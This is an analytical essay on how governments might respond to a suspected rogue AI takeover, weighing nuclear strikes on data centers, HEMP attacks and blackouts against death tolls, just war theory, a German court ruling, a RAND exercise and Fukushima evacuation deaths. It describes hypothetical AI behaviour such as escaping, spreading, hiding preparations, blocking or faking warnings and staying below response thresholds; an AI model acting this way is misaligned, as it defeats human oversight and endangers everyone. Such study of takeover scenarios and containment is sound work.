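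The number of immediate deaths would depend mainly on how many people lived near the site. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons (equal to 15,000 tons of TNT) and devastated about 12 square kilometers. It killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The area of blast damage grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 100-kiloton weapon would devastate roughly:

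12 × (100 ÷ 15)^(2/3) ≈ 42 square kilometers

Suppose a government used one such weapon on each of three data centers, one in farmland with 20 people per square kilometer, one in a suburb with 1,000, and one in a dense city with 10,000. About 840 people would live in the devastated area around the first, about 42,000 around the second, and about 420,000 around the third. These figures are not death tolls, because some people inside the area would survive and some outside it would die. But moving a data center from a city to the countryside could reduce the toll by a factor of several hundred.

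Many of the injured would also die for lack of treatment. The United States has only around 2,000 beds in burn units, and one explosion over a city could leave tens of thousands of people with serious burns. Hospitals near the explosion would be damaged or out of reach.

No published study estimates how many people would die in nuclear strikes on AI-controlled sites. Studies of nuclear war usually assume attacks on cities or military bases, so their death totals don't apply to strikes on data centers elsewhere.

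### How burning cities could cause a famine

If a nuclear explosion starts fires across a city, they can merge into a firestorm, which draws air in from all sides and sends a column of hot smoke upward. Soot in the smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so it may rise further. Below about 12 kilometers, rain usually washes soot out within days or weeks. If the soot reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay there for years and spread around the world.

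Less sunlight then reaches the ground. Temperatures fall, growing seasons shorten and some regions get less rain. Countries that took no part in the war could lose their harvests. A HEMP attack wouldn't do this by itself, because explosions at that height don't set cities on fire.

The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from a 2022 study led by climate scientists at Rutgers University. The researchers ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, used the results to simulate crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed.

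| | Smallest scenario | Largest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| War | India and Pakistan | The United States, its allies and Russia |
| Weapons | 100, each of 15 kilotons | 4,400, each of 100 kilotons |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Greatest cooling in farming regions | 1.5°C | 14.8°C |
| Loss of crop calories worldwide | 7% on average in the first five years | about 90% in the third and fourth years |
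| Direct deaths | 27 million | 360 million |
| People without food by the end of the second year | 255 million | 5.3 billion |

The Rutgers study also produced the often-quoted figure of more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan. That figure comes from the study's larger scenarios, with 250 to 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each.

The famine figures depend heavily on what people do. They are based on a scenario in which countries stop trading food, stored food has all been eaten by the end of the first year, and people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. In this scenario, each country feeds as many people as it can and the rest get nothing.

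The assumption that countries stop trading food matters most in the smallest scenario, where it accounts for much of the toll. In the same model, ending all food trade in 2010 without any war would have left about 5% of the population, or around 350 million people, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest scenario, where eating livestock feed makes up for some of the loss. If countries shared their food evenly in that scenario, there would be enough for everyone, according to the model.

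Sharing would help much less in the largest scenario, because the world would have lost more than three-quarters of its food calories. The 5.3 billion figure isn't a forecast. The model leaves out greenhouses, hardier crops and foods such as seaweed, which could save lives. It also leaves out fuel and fertilizer shortages, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which could make the famine worse.

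Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates from climate simulations that 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years. The total could reach 75,000 over the following century, still far below the famine estimates.

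### Would the soot rise high enough?

Scientists at two American nuclear weapons laboratories have challenged the assumption that so much soot would reach the stratosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to how each group calculates the amount of soot and what kind of fire it expects in a bombed city.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war as in the smallest scenario, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million usually assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometers. The cooling was much smaller than in earlier studies, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometers, it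 found effects on temperature and rainfall similar to those in earlier work. The two sides agree fairly well on what high soot would do to the climate and disagree mainly about the fires.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the climate effects depend on how much fuel there is to burn. Simulated fires that burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square meter caused no global cooling, because the soot soon left the lower atmosphere. With 160 kilograms per square meter and 100 fires like the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

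Evidence from real fires is consistent with both views. Smoke from huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere, warmed by the sun, and stayed there for months. This supports the idea that soot can lift itself once it is high enough. But those fires burned forests rather than cities, and they put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest famine scenario. The atomic bombs dropped in 1945 caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, so a nuclear attack on a city doesn't always cause one.

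Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, suggests that the laboratories' interests affect their judgment. The laboratories design America's nuclear weapons, and a threat to strike first is less credible if smoke from the enemy's cities would starve the attacker too. Ross also accuses their scientists of refusing to collaborate with the university researchers. These interests are a reason to check the laboratories' fire simulations carefully, but they don't make the simulations wrong. Livermore also found serious cooling when enough fuel burned, which gives some support to the university researchers.

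The National Academies' review did not settle the argument. It ran no models of its own and didn't cover the effects of fallout. It found large uncertainties about what would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how high the smoke would rise. Uncertainty accumulates at each later step, from climate to harvests to human behavior, and the National Academies concluded that the outcome of any given war therefore can't be estimated precisely.

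The review also recommended more realistic scenarios for future studies, with 2,000 warheads in a large war, 400 in a medium one, 150 in a small one and a single warhead in the smallest. The large war uses fewer than half as many weapons as the scenario behind the 5.3 billion figure. A United Nations panel is due to publish an assessment in 2027, according to Ross.

None of these famine estimates can be scaled down to a few strikes on data centers. Dividing the 255 million famine deaths by 100 weapons would not give a meaningful toll per weapon, because the estimate assumes 100 burning cities and a worldwide end to food trade. A few fires might put almost no soot into the stratosphere, especially if the targets were in open country with little to burn. A limited attack on an AI would be very unlikely to cause a global famine unless it led to a larger nuclear war.

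### Why other countries might shoot back

Satellites can detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes, and radar can then show where the missile is heading. Neither can show whether its warhead will explode in space to stop an AI or over a capital city. Leaders would have very little time to find out, because a missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15.

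A HEMP attack would be especially alarming because a nuclear war could plausibly begin with one. An attacker could use the pulse to disable radars and communications before launching the rest of its missiles. Vermeer considers credible signals of intent essential, but even a government that believed them might fear losing its ability to retaliate if it waited.

Russia's published nuclear policy lists several conditions under which the country might use nuclear weapons, including reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia and attacks on critical sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. A HEMP attack over Russia could meet both conditions. The policy doesn't commit Russia to retaliate, but it gives other countries good reason to expect that Russia might.

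In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rise from near the coast of Norway. They feared it was an American submarine missile, possibly one meant to blind Russian radar with a high-altitude explosion. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the case used to authorize a nuclear launch. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and within minutes the Russians could see that it wasn't heading for them. Accounts differ on how close Russia came to responding, but this was a single unarmed rocket in a fairly friendly period, whereas Vermeer's extreme example involves 150 nuclear explosions.

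A small chance of a large nuclear war could outweigh every other death in the response. Suppose, as an invented example, that a HEMP attack had a 1% chance of starting the 4,400-weapon war in the largest scenario. Using that study's 360 million direct deaths, the expected toll from retaliation would be:

360 million × 0.01 = 3.6 million deaths

If its famine estimate is also right, the expected death toll would be more than 50 million. Nobody knows the real probability, and the famine estimate may be far too high. But a government that left out retaliation could badly underestimate how many people its plan might kill.

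If a country exploded the weapons only over its own territory, it would reduce the danger but not remove it. Other countries would still see the launches. A pulse covering a million square kilometers would reach more than 500 kilometers in every direction, far enough to cross many borders, and an explosion in space could damage other countries' satellites. Limiting the explosions this way would also leave copies of the AI abroad untouched.

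### What warning or agreement could change

Governments already warn each other about some launches, but a warning works only if it reaches the radar crews and they believe it. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, which in practice have been tests. Norway had warned Russia about its rocket in 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews.

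A government would find it much harder to believe a warning that a launch was meant to fight an AI if the missiles were armed and heading for its own country. An attacker planning a real first strike could make the same claim, and nobody could inspect the warheads in flight. The AI might also send false warnings or block real ones. A credible warning would probably need other evidence, such as signs of the AI's attack that several governments had seen for themselves.

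Governments could agree in advance on what evidence would justify a launch, how many missiles each country might use and what paths those missiles would follow. They could also let foreign officers watch the preparations. These measures might persuade a rival that it was not under attack, though no existing agreement covers nuclear explosions meant to stop an AI.

Civilians who were warned could unplug equipment from long cables and shelter from fallout, but the AI might use the same warning to shield its own hardware.

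A good agreement would also remove much of the reason for using HEMP. A government willing to let another country disable its grid could usually switch the grid off itself, without risking a nuclear war or burning out its transformers. The exception is a government that has lost control of its power system. A HEMP attack might look more necessary against a government that refused to cooperate, but it would also be more likely to provoke a nuclear response.

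## When would a response that kills many people be justified?

On the simplest view, a deadly response is justified if it saves more people than it kills. A government could not know this beforehand, so it would have to compare the deaths it expected to prevent with those it expected to cause. Critics of this view think people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others, even when killing them would save more lives.

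### Comparing the deaths

Suppose a government suspects that an AI takeover attempt is under way. Let p be the chance that the threat is real and would succeed if nobody responded, and let D be the number of people who would die in a successful takeover. If nobody responds, the expected number of deaths from a takeover is p × D.

Let q be the share of that chance that the response removes. A response with a q of 0.1 would cut a 50% chance of takeover to 45%. Let C be the number of people the response kills who would otherwise have lived. Counting only people alive today, the response saves lives on balance when:

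p × q × D > C

As an illustration, take D to be 4 billion, about half the people alive, which is Greenblatt's guess in his Redwood Research notes. Take q to be 0.1, which is an invented figure. Against an otherwise certain takeover, the response would save 0.1 × 4 billion = 400 million people on average. If it killed 10 million, it would save lives on balance whenever p was above:

10 million ÷ 400 million = 2.5%

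If C were 500 million, p would have to be above 125%, which is impossible. The response would kill more people than it saved even if the government were certain of a takeover.

A government that acted at exactly the 2.5% threshold would stop a takeover about once in every 400 crises. In the other 399, it would kill 10 million people and gain nothing, because no successful takeover was coming or because the response didn't stop it. Over all 400, the responses would kill as many people as they saved, since 400 × 10 million is 4 billion, but few people would be comfortable with that policy.

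Short responses pass the test much more easily. Blacking out the United States for two days might kill about 4,700 people, based on a rough extrapolation from New York's 2003 blackout. Even if the nationwide blackout removed only a thousandth of the danger, it would save lives on balance at any p above about 0.12%.

C leaves out people the AI would have killed anyway, which matters when a takeover looks nearly certain. Suppose a worldwide blackout kills 500 million people and has a 10% chance of stopping an otherwise certain takeover. In the other 90% of cases, the AI would later have killed about half of the blackout's victims. On average, the blackout therefore adds about 275 million deaths, fewer than the 400 million it prevents. Counting this way can make a response look better because its victims were likely to die anyway.

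### Why q is the hardest number to estimate

The table shows the lowest p at which a response saves lives on balance, with D still at 4 billion.

| Share of the danger removed (q) | Response kills 10 million | Response kills 100 million | Response kills 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | never | never |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 25% | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 14% |

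Estimates of C can at least start from real blackouts and attacks, but they are very rough for anything that lasts months. D is a guess, but Greenblatt thinks the difference between a takeover that kills 25% of people and one that kills 90% probably shouldn't change people's actions much. In the 10-million example, going from 25% to 90% lowers the threshold for p from 5% to 1.4%. A plausible error in q could change the threshold much more.

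Nobody has fought a rogue AI, so q cannot be estimated from past cases. An AI that expected the response would also prepare for it and hide its preparations. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world.

q could even be negative. If the response left people less able to keep fighting, it could make a takeover more likely. It would then be unjustified however few people it killed.

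Timing makes q harder to judge. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes, before it has spread to enough machines to survive losing a few. Suppose p is 10% and q is 0.5 during this period, but a month later p is 90% and q is 0.01. Acting early would save 200 million people on average, compared with 36 million for acting late. A government that waited for better evidence might get it only when the response would barely work.

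### Comparing a response with a milder one

Doing nothing is rarely the only alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shutting down selected data centers would remove 8% of the danger and kill 100,000 people, while a long blackout would remove 10% and kill 10 million. The blackout removes only an extra 2% of the danger, and it costs an extra 9.9 million lives. It is the better choice only when p is above:

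9.9 million ÷ (0.02 × 4 billion) ≈ 12%

When the alternative was doing nothing, the same blackout needed a p of only 2.5% to be justified. Officials who wanted to use a drastic measure could therefore make it look much better by leaving a milder one out of the comparison.

### Human control and future generations

D counts deaths, but people who survived a takeover would also lose control over their future. Greenblatt thinks the future would probably be much worse even if humanity didn't go extinct. To allow for this, let L be the loss beyond the deaths of people alive today, measured in lives:

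p × q × (D + L) > C

If p is 10%, q is 0.1 and C is 500 million, D + L must exceed 50 billion, so L must exceed 46 billion. Even someone who thought living under an AI's control was as bad as death could count only the 4 billion survivors toward L, so the rest would have to come from people who haven't been born.

Some philosophers would count the people who could live in the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and most of human history might still lie ahead.

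A simple calculation shows how heavily this could weigh. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 100 million people would be born each year. Over a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, that makes 100 trillion people. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25%, which gives an expected loss of 25 trillion. With q still at 0.1, a response that killed 500 million people would then be justified at any p above:

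500 million ÷ (0.1 × 25 trillion) = 0.02%

On this view, how the deaths in D are distributed also matters. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. An even chance of killing nobody or everybody gives the same D as the certain death of half of humanity, but is far worse for future generations.

The trouble is that the same calculation would let a government kill 4 billion people over a danger of 0.16%, or about 1 in 600. Part of the answer is that a response on that scale could itself lead to extinction. In this example, it would reduce the chance of extinction by:

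0.0016 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 1 in 25,000

Killing half of humanity would almost certainly create a larger risk than that, so the response fails even by its own standard.

That answer doesn't work for smaller massacres. A response that killed 50 million people, with little risk of extinction, would be justified if the danger had a probability of 1 in 50,000. An official could always claim that the probability was at least that high, and nobody could prove otherwise. Some philosophers avoid the problem by denying that never being born harms anyone. But this view implies that a painless end to humanity would deprive no future person of anything, which many people find hard to accept. It seems reasonable to give extinction extra weight, but only when there is strong evidence of an attack.

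### Matching the response to the damage

Gruetzemacher suggests setting one damage threshold for Class 1 measures, such as large network shutdowns, and another for Class 2 measures, such as national blackouts. The government would use a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeded the threshold for that class. Each threshold should be of the same order of magnitude as the damage the measures would cause, so a blackout that would kill 10 million people would require an incident on roughly that scale.

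If this means damage the AI has already done, it's a poor rule, because the response can't save people who are already dead. The rule would trigger the blackout after an AI had killed 10 million people, even if it could do no more harm, but not when an AI that had killed nobody was about to take over. An AI that knew the rule could also stay below the threshold until it was ready. Damage already done is still useful evidence, because it shows the threat is real and so raises p.

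The rule works better if it refers to the damage the AI would go on to do, but it then compares p × D with C and leaves out q. With D at 4 billion and C at 10 million, the rule would trigger the response at a p of 0.25%, while the formula requires 2.5% when q is 0.1. That tenfold gap is about the largest acceptable for a rule based on orders of magnitude. If q were 0.01, a government following the rule could kill 100 times as many people as it saved.

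Gruetzemacher is stricter about Class 2 measures. He would require extremely high confidence that the threat is real and authorization at the highest political level. If that confidence means 95%, a government would have to hold back at a p of 50%, even when a response that killed 10 million people would save 200 million on average. Waiting for such confidence could therefore lead to many more deaths, and he acknowledges that it may not come quickly. But the requirement is easier to defend because it would also bind governments that overestimated the danger or lied about it.

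A government would also have to repeat the comparison during the response. A blackout that was justified on the first day might not be justified in the third week. The decision to continue should depend on how much danger another week without power would remove and how many more people it would kill. Deaths that have already happened shouldn't count for or against continuing, though leaders may be tempted to keep the power off so that those people won't have died in vain.

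### Necessity and proportionality

A dialysis patient whom the response would kill could accept all of this arithmetic and still say that the government has no right to kill her. Her objection matters in just war theory, the main philosophical tradition on when and how to fight. Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* that, under this theory, a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong. It must have a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide, and a competent authority must declare it. Stopping an AI takeover would be a just cause if anything is, so the argument is mainly about the people the response would kill.

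*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar, 2012) lists four conditions that philosophers generally accept for self-defense. The defender must face an unjustified threat and have some grounds for putting their own interests before the target's. The force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. Destroying a rogue AI could meet all four conditions. But the dialysis patient threatens nobody, and there is no obvious reason to put other people's interests before hers. Self-defense can justify attacking the AI, but a government needs some other justification for killing her in the process.

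The blackout fails the necessity requirement if a milder measure would work as well, though philosophers disagree about how much extra danger defenders must accept to spare bystanders. Even when nothing milder would work, the response must be proportionate. In Michael Walzer's influential version of this requirement, as Lazar (2017) summarizes it in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, unintended harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military objective.

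Under the formula, killing one person to save one other breaks even. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone, so they would require a larger benefit. Suppose each person the response kills counts as much as ten people it saves. With D at 4 billion and q at 0.1, a response that killed 10 million people would need a p of 25%, and killing more than 40 million would not be justified at any p. There is no agreed figure for this weighting. Anyone who chooses ten must also accept letting nine equally innocent people die to avoid killing one.

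### Does it matter that the deaths are a side effect?

The doctrine of double effect allows some acts that predictably kill innocent people. Its usual form sets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the deaths are not the means to that effect, and the good is great enough to outweigh the deaths. Under this doctrine, a pilot may bomb a weapons factory knowing that some nearby residents will die, but may not bomb the residents to frighten their government into surrender.

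Most containment would kill people as a side effect, as bombing a factory kills civilians nearby. A blackout meant to stop the AI might kill a patient on a ventilator, but it would work just as well if she had a battery and lived. A strike meant to kill engineers the AI had coerced into maintaining its computers would be different, because it would work by killing them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws this distinction, between using people's deaths to gain something and killing people to remove a threat they themselves pose. Bystanders who die in a blackout fit neither description, because the government gains nothing from their deaths and they pose no threat.

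Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders face a moral emergency whenever they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people, not only when the killing is intentional. The argument is persuasive when a government expects millions of deaths, because it would be strange to agonize over deliberately killing one engineer but treat a million foreseen deaths as a regrettable side effect.

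But abandoning the distinction would have a drawback too. A government whose plan causes deaths only as a side effect has every reason to prevent as many as it can, for example by giving patients batteries, while a government that needs the deaths has a reason to stop people from escaping. The doctrine therefore helps rule out some plans, but it doesn't make millions of deaths acceptable.

### Supreme emergency

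In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that a society may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His example was the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain seemed to have no other way to prevent a Nazi victory. He didn't think the emergency excused the later bombing, when Britain had other means. He thought leaders who ordered such attacks did wrong and bore the guilt for it, even in a true emergency.

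An AI takeover attempt in progress would meet Walzer's test for a supreme emergency at least as well as the threat of a Nazi victory, because it would threaten every society at once, but a suspicion that an AI might escape next year would not meet it. *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”* (Lund, 2011) defends a narrow exemption that allows attacks on civilians only when they are necessary to avoid an imminent and disastrous defeat. A 2.5% danger that the response would reduce by a tenth falls far short of that standard.

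The philosopher Brian Orend thinks leaders in a supreme emergency have only wrong options but should still follow some rules. They should act only as a last resort, announce what they are doing, appeal for outside help and have a reasonable chance of success. Against an AI, a public announcement could make the response fail. Requiring a reasonable chance of success would rule out many desperate measures, although someone facing certain extinction might think any chance was worth taking.

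Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that some just war theorists see the protection of civilians as absolute, while others would override it only in the most extreme cases. Bellamy argues in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that even an emergency doesn't justify overriding it. The best objection to an absolute rule is that if the AI is about to kill everyone, the civilians it protects will die anyway. Defenders of the rule can reply that frightened leaders often believe they face such an emergency when they don't, so allowing exceptions would lead to more deaths from false alarms than it would prevent.

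A response to a false alarm would also wrong the people it killed, even if leaders had good reason to believe in the threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a prankster who pretends to be a suicide bomber and is shot dead by a police officer. The killing is less wrong because the officer's belief was reasonable, but it still seems objectively wrong. People who died in a mistaken blackout would have a stronger complaint than the prankster, since they did nothing to cause the mistake.

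### The German court and the hijacked airliner

A 2005 German law let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down. It held that killing the passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and violate their human dignity, which the German constitution protects without exception. The state has a duty to save the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

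The judges rejected several defenses of the law. They called the idea that people consent to a shootdown when they board a plane "an entirely preposterous fiction". They also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a person's life has the same protection however little of it remains. The same reasoning would forbid excluding from C the people whom the AI would have killed later. The judges also doubted that officials could be sure in time of what was happening on board.

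The judges found that shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, or nobody, would not violate the right to life or human dignity. But they voided the provision even for those cases, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it. Under their reasoning on rights, Germany would not violate human dignity by destroying an AI-controlled drone or an empty data center, provided that nobody was in danger.

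A blackout is harder to classify. Patients on ventilators resemble the passengers in that they are trapped and the state can predict that many will die. But they also resemble people on the ground whom falling debris might hit. The judges thought officials should weigh the danger from debris case by case, and didn't treat it as a reason to strike down the law. They noted expert advice against shooting down a plane when debris was certain to harm people in densely populated areas. The comparison with debris is stronger when rescuers can still reach the patients, and weakens as the blackout grows.

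The judges also didn't decide whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives if this was the only way to protect society from an attack meant to destroy it, since the hijackings covered by the law didn't threaten the state's existence. An AI takeover attempt would, so this open question is the one that matters most here. They also didn't decide whether an official who ordered a shootdown anyway would be guilty of a crime.

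*Shooting Down Hijacked Airplanes?*, a commentary on the ruling, calls the court's approach the "absolutization" of human dignity. People in the hijackers' target have dignity too, and a state that refuses to shoot may let them die along with the passengers. The court's position is more attractive if governments sometimes misjudge who is doomed, which the judges thought likely.

### People who had no say

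A large response would probably kill people in countries that had no part in the decision. If the threat was real, the response would also save people in those countries, so a government could argue that their populations would have agreed to it. The German judges' scorn for imagined consent applies here too, and the arithmetic doesn't always support the government's claim.

Suppose p is 10%, q is 0.1 and a takeover would kill half the people in every country. The response then lowers each person's risk of dying by half a percentage point, which in a country of 50 million people saves 250,000 lives on average. If the response cut off that country's power and killed 1% of its people, it would kill 500,000. Its citizens would have good reason to refuse, even if the response saved far more people worldwide. Its ventilator patients would have even better reason, because their risk would be far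 above average.

The argument for acting without consent is stronger when a country hosts the AI and its government won't shut it down. That government would be imposing a danger on everyone else, and people in other countries shouldn't have to die because of its refusal. But the country's citizens may have had no more influence over the decision than anyone abroad.

Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* whether our enemies could use Walzer's exemption too. If everyone can use it, a country that loses its power grid to a foreign attack could claim a supreme emergency and strike back. Governments could prevent some of this retaliation by agreeing beforehand on who may order a deadly response to an AI takeover attempt and what evidence they need. A country that helped write those rules would still suffer if others cut its power, but it would have had a say in how that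 decision was made.

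## Would leaders in a crisis choose well?

Leaders who suspected an AI takeover attempt might have to choose a response within hours, without knowing who was attacking. No government has had to do this. The closest evidence comes from a crisis exercise at RAND, the 2011 evacuation around Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and the AI incidents of 2026, which fell far short of a takeover attempt. This evidence suggests that capable, well-meaning people could easily do more harm than good.

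### A cyberattack from an unknown enemy

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which was run four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each run took two hours and required no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The fourth run was the only one in which every player was an official.

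The story began with a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. After participants discussed what to advise, the story jumped ahead a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had taken over factories. They communicated with nobody, and their motives were unknown.

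Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the response might require a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

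Smith and colleagues report that when participants couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real rogue AI would probably leave its opponents just as unsure for weeks.

Participants also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attacker reached it, but they couldn't say which systems those were or whether the government could carry out a large shutdown. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Using that list to choose what to disconnect is dangerous because it includes sectors that need protecting, such as health care, water and food.

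They expected their emergency measures to have large side effects on society, but they didn't know what those would be and asked for more analysis. Without it, they couldn't compare the deaths a measure might cause with the deaths it might prevent.

Once they knew they were fighting an AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, participants disagreed about what to ask the public to do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

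Participants found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But isolating a data center could harm patients if hospitals relied on it.

An exercise like this reveals what people don't know better than it predicts what they would do. The participants knew that nobody would die, and they chose from options RAND supplied. RAND also announced the culprit after a week, so the exercise couldn't test how long a real government might keep blaming the wrong enemy. The findings come from notes that RAND analysts reviewed afterwards, and don't include a count of which options each group chose or an estimate of how many people those options would have killed.

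The participants' ignorance about what to unplug is harder to attribute to the game. Several had held senior government posts, and they said the United States had not done the thinking needed for a plan for what to unplug. A secret plan might exist, but it would be of limited use if the officials in charge had never heard of it.

### Acting too soon and acting too late

A government can respond to a false alarm, or respond to a real attempt only after the AI has spread too widely to stop. A response that late may kill people without preventing the deaths from the takeover.

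Leaders can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. If they act on weak evidence, they will have more false alarms, and if they wait for strong evidence, they will be late more often. An invented example shows how steep the trade-off could be. Suppose that for every real takeover attempt there are 1,000 other incidents that look similar at first, such as ordinary cyberattacks and software faults. After one day, investigators recognize a real attempt 90% of the time but also mistake 1% of the other incidents for one. For each real attempt, they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 10 false ones on average, so the chance that an alarm is real is:

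0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

Now suppose that after a week they mistake only 0.1% of the other incidents. The chance that an alarm is real rises to:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

Waiting the extra six days makes the evidence much better but also gives the AI more time to copy itself. The faster it spreads, the more often leaders have to choose between acting on the 8% and acting too late. Better attribution would reduce both errors, because leaders could have on the first day the evidence that now takes a week.

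Leaders who blame the wrong enemy can raise a false alarm and miss the real threat at the same time. If the United States responded to a rogue AI by mobilizing against China, the mobilization could lead to a war, possibly a nuclear one, and nobody would be containing the AI in the meantime.

An attacker can cause this kind of mistake on purpose. In 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and some of its code pointed to North Korean hackers. The US Justice Department later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack and said they had deliberately imitated the North Koreans. An AI could plant similar evidence, or stage small incidents until officials tired of false alarms.

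### An evacuation deadlier than the radiation

The best-measured case of a deadly overreaction is the evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which an earthquake and tsunami crippled on March 11, 2011. The next day, the Japanese government ordered everyone within 20 kilometers to leave. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometers away to stay indoors or leave voluntarily.

Futaba Hospital was 4.6 kilometers from the plant, and 39 of its 338 patients died during the emergency evacuation, according to *Importance of individualized disaster preparedness for hospitalized or institutionalized patients*. By the end of March, the total had reached 50. *Case study of medical evacuation* reports that Futaba's patients went first to a general evacuation center full of healthy people and only later to other hospitals. All four hospitals within 20 kilometers of the plant should have had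 an evacuation plan, but only one did. The hospital patients who died in the evacuation had conditions such as kidney failure and hypothermia. *Implications of the evacuation of hospitalized patients in a nuclear emergency* attributes their deaths to interrupted medical care because none had received an excessive dose of radiation.

Nursing homes farther away had more time and still lost many residents. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) covers five homes in Minamisoma. All five were outside the compulsory evacuation zone, but their managers evacuated everyone within two weeks because they feared radiation and were running short of food, fuel and medicines. Of the 328 residents, 75 died within about a year. The death rate was 2.7 times what it had been over the previous five years (95% confidence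 interval 2.0 to 3.5).

Death rates differed widely between the homes. One home left without government help, in unsuitable vehicles, and 23 of its 72 residents died. The places that received residents from this home and two others weren't ready for them. People slept on simple floor mattresses, and medical supplies stopped for three days. Another home had its own medical service and government support, and only 6 of its 87 residents died, no more than in normal times. Better organization probably helped, but its residents were in rehabilitation and less frail than those of another home, which also had government support and where 25 of 69 died. The distance people traveled made no clear difference.

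Nomura and colleagues had no comparison group that stayed, so they couldn't separate the effects of the evacuation from those of the shock of the disaster. *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher* (2015), by Murakami, Ono and colleagues, compared three of the Minamisoma homes with two in the neighboring city of Soma that didn't evacuate. Over the first 90 days, the share of residents still alive fell by about 21 percentage points in the evacuated homes and about 8 in the homes that stayed, after adjusting for age, sex and care needs.

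Murakami and colleagues then compared the evacuation with the radiation it avoided by adding up the days of life that 191 residents and 184 staff would lose in each case. Counting deaths alone would be misleading, because the evacuation killed people within months, while radiation can cause cancer decades later. Japan's limit for ordering people to leave was 20 millisieverts in a year, and international guidance says that protective measures are almost always justified as the dose approaches 100 millisieverts.

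| What happens to the three homes | Total days of life lost |
|---|---|
| They evacuate in a hurry, as they really did | about 11,000 |
| They stay for 90 more days at the real radiation levels | 27, from radiation |
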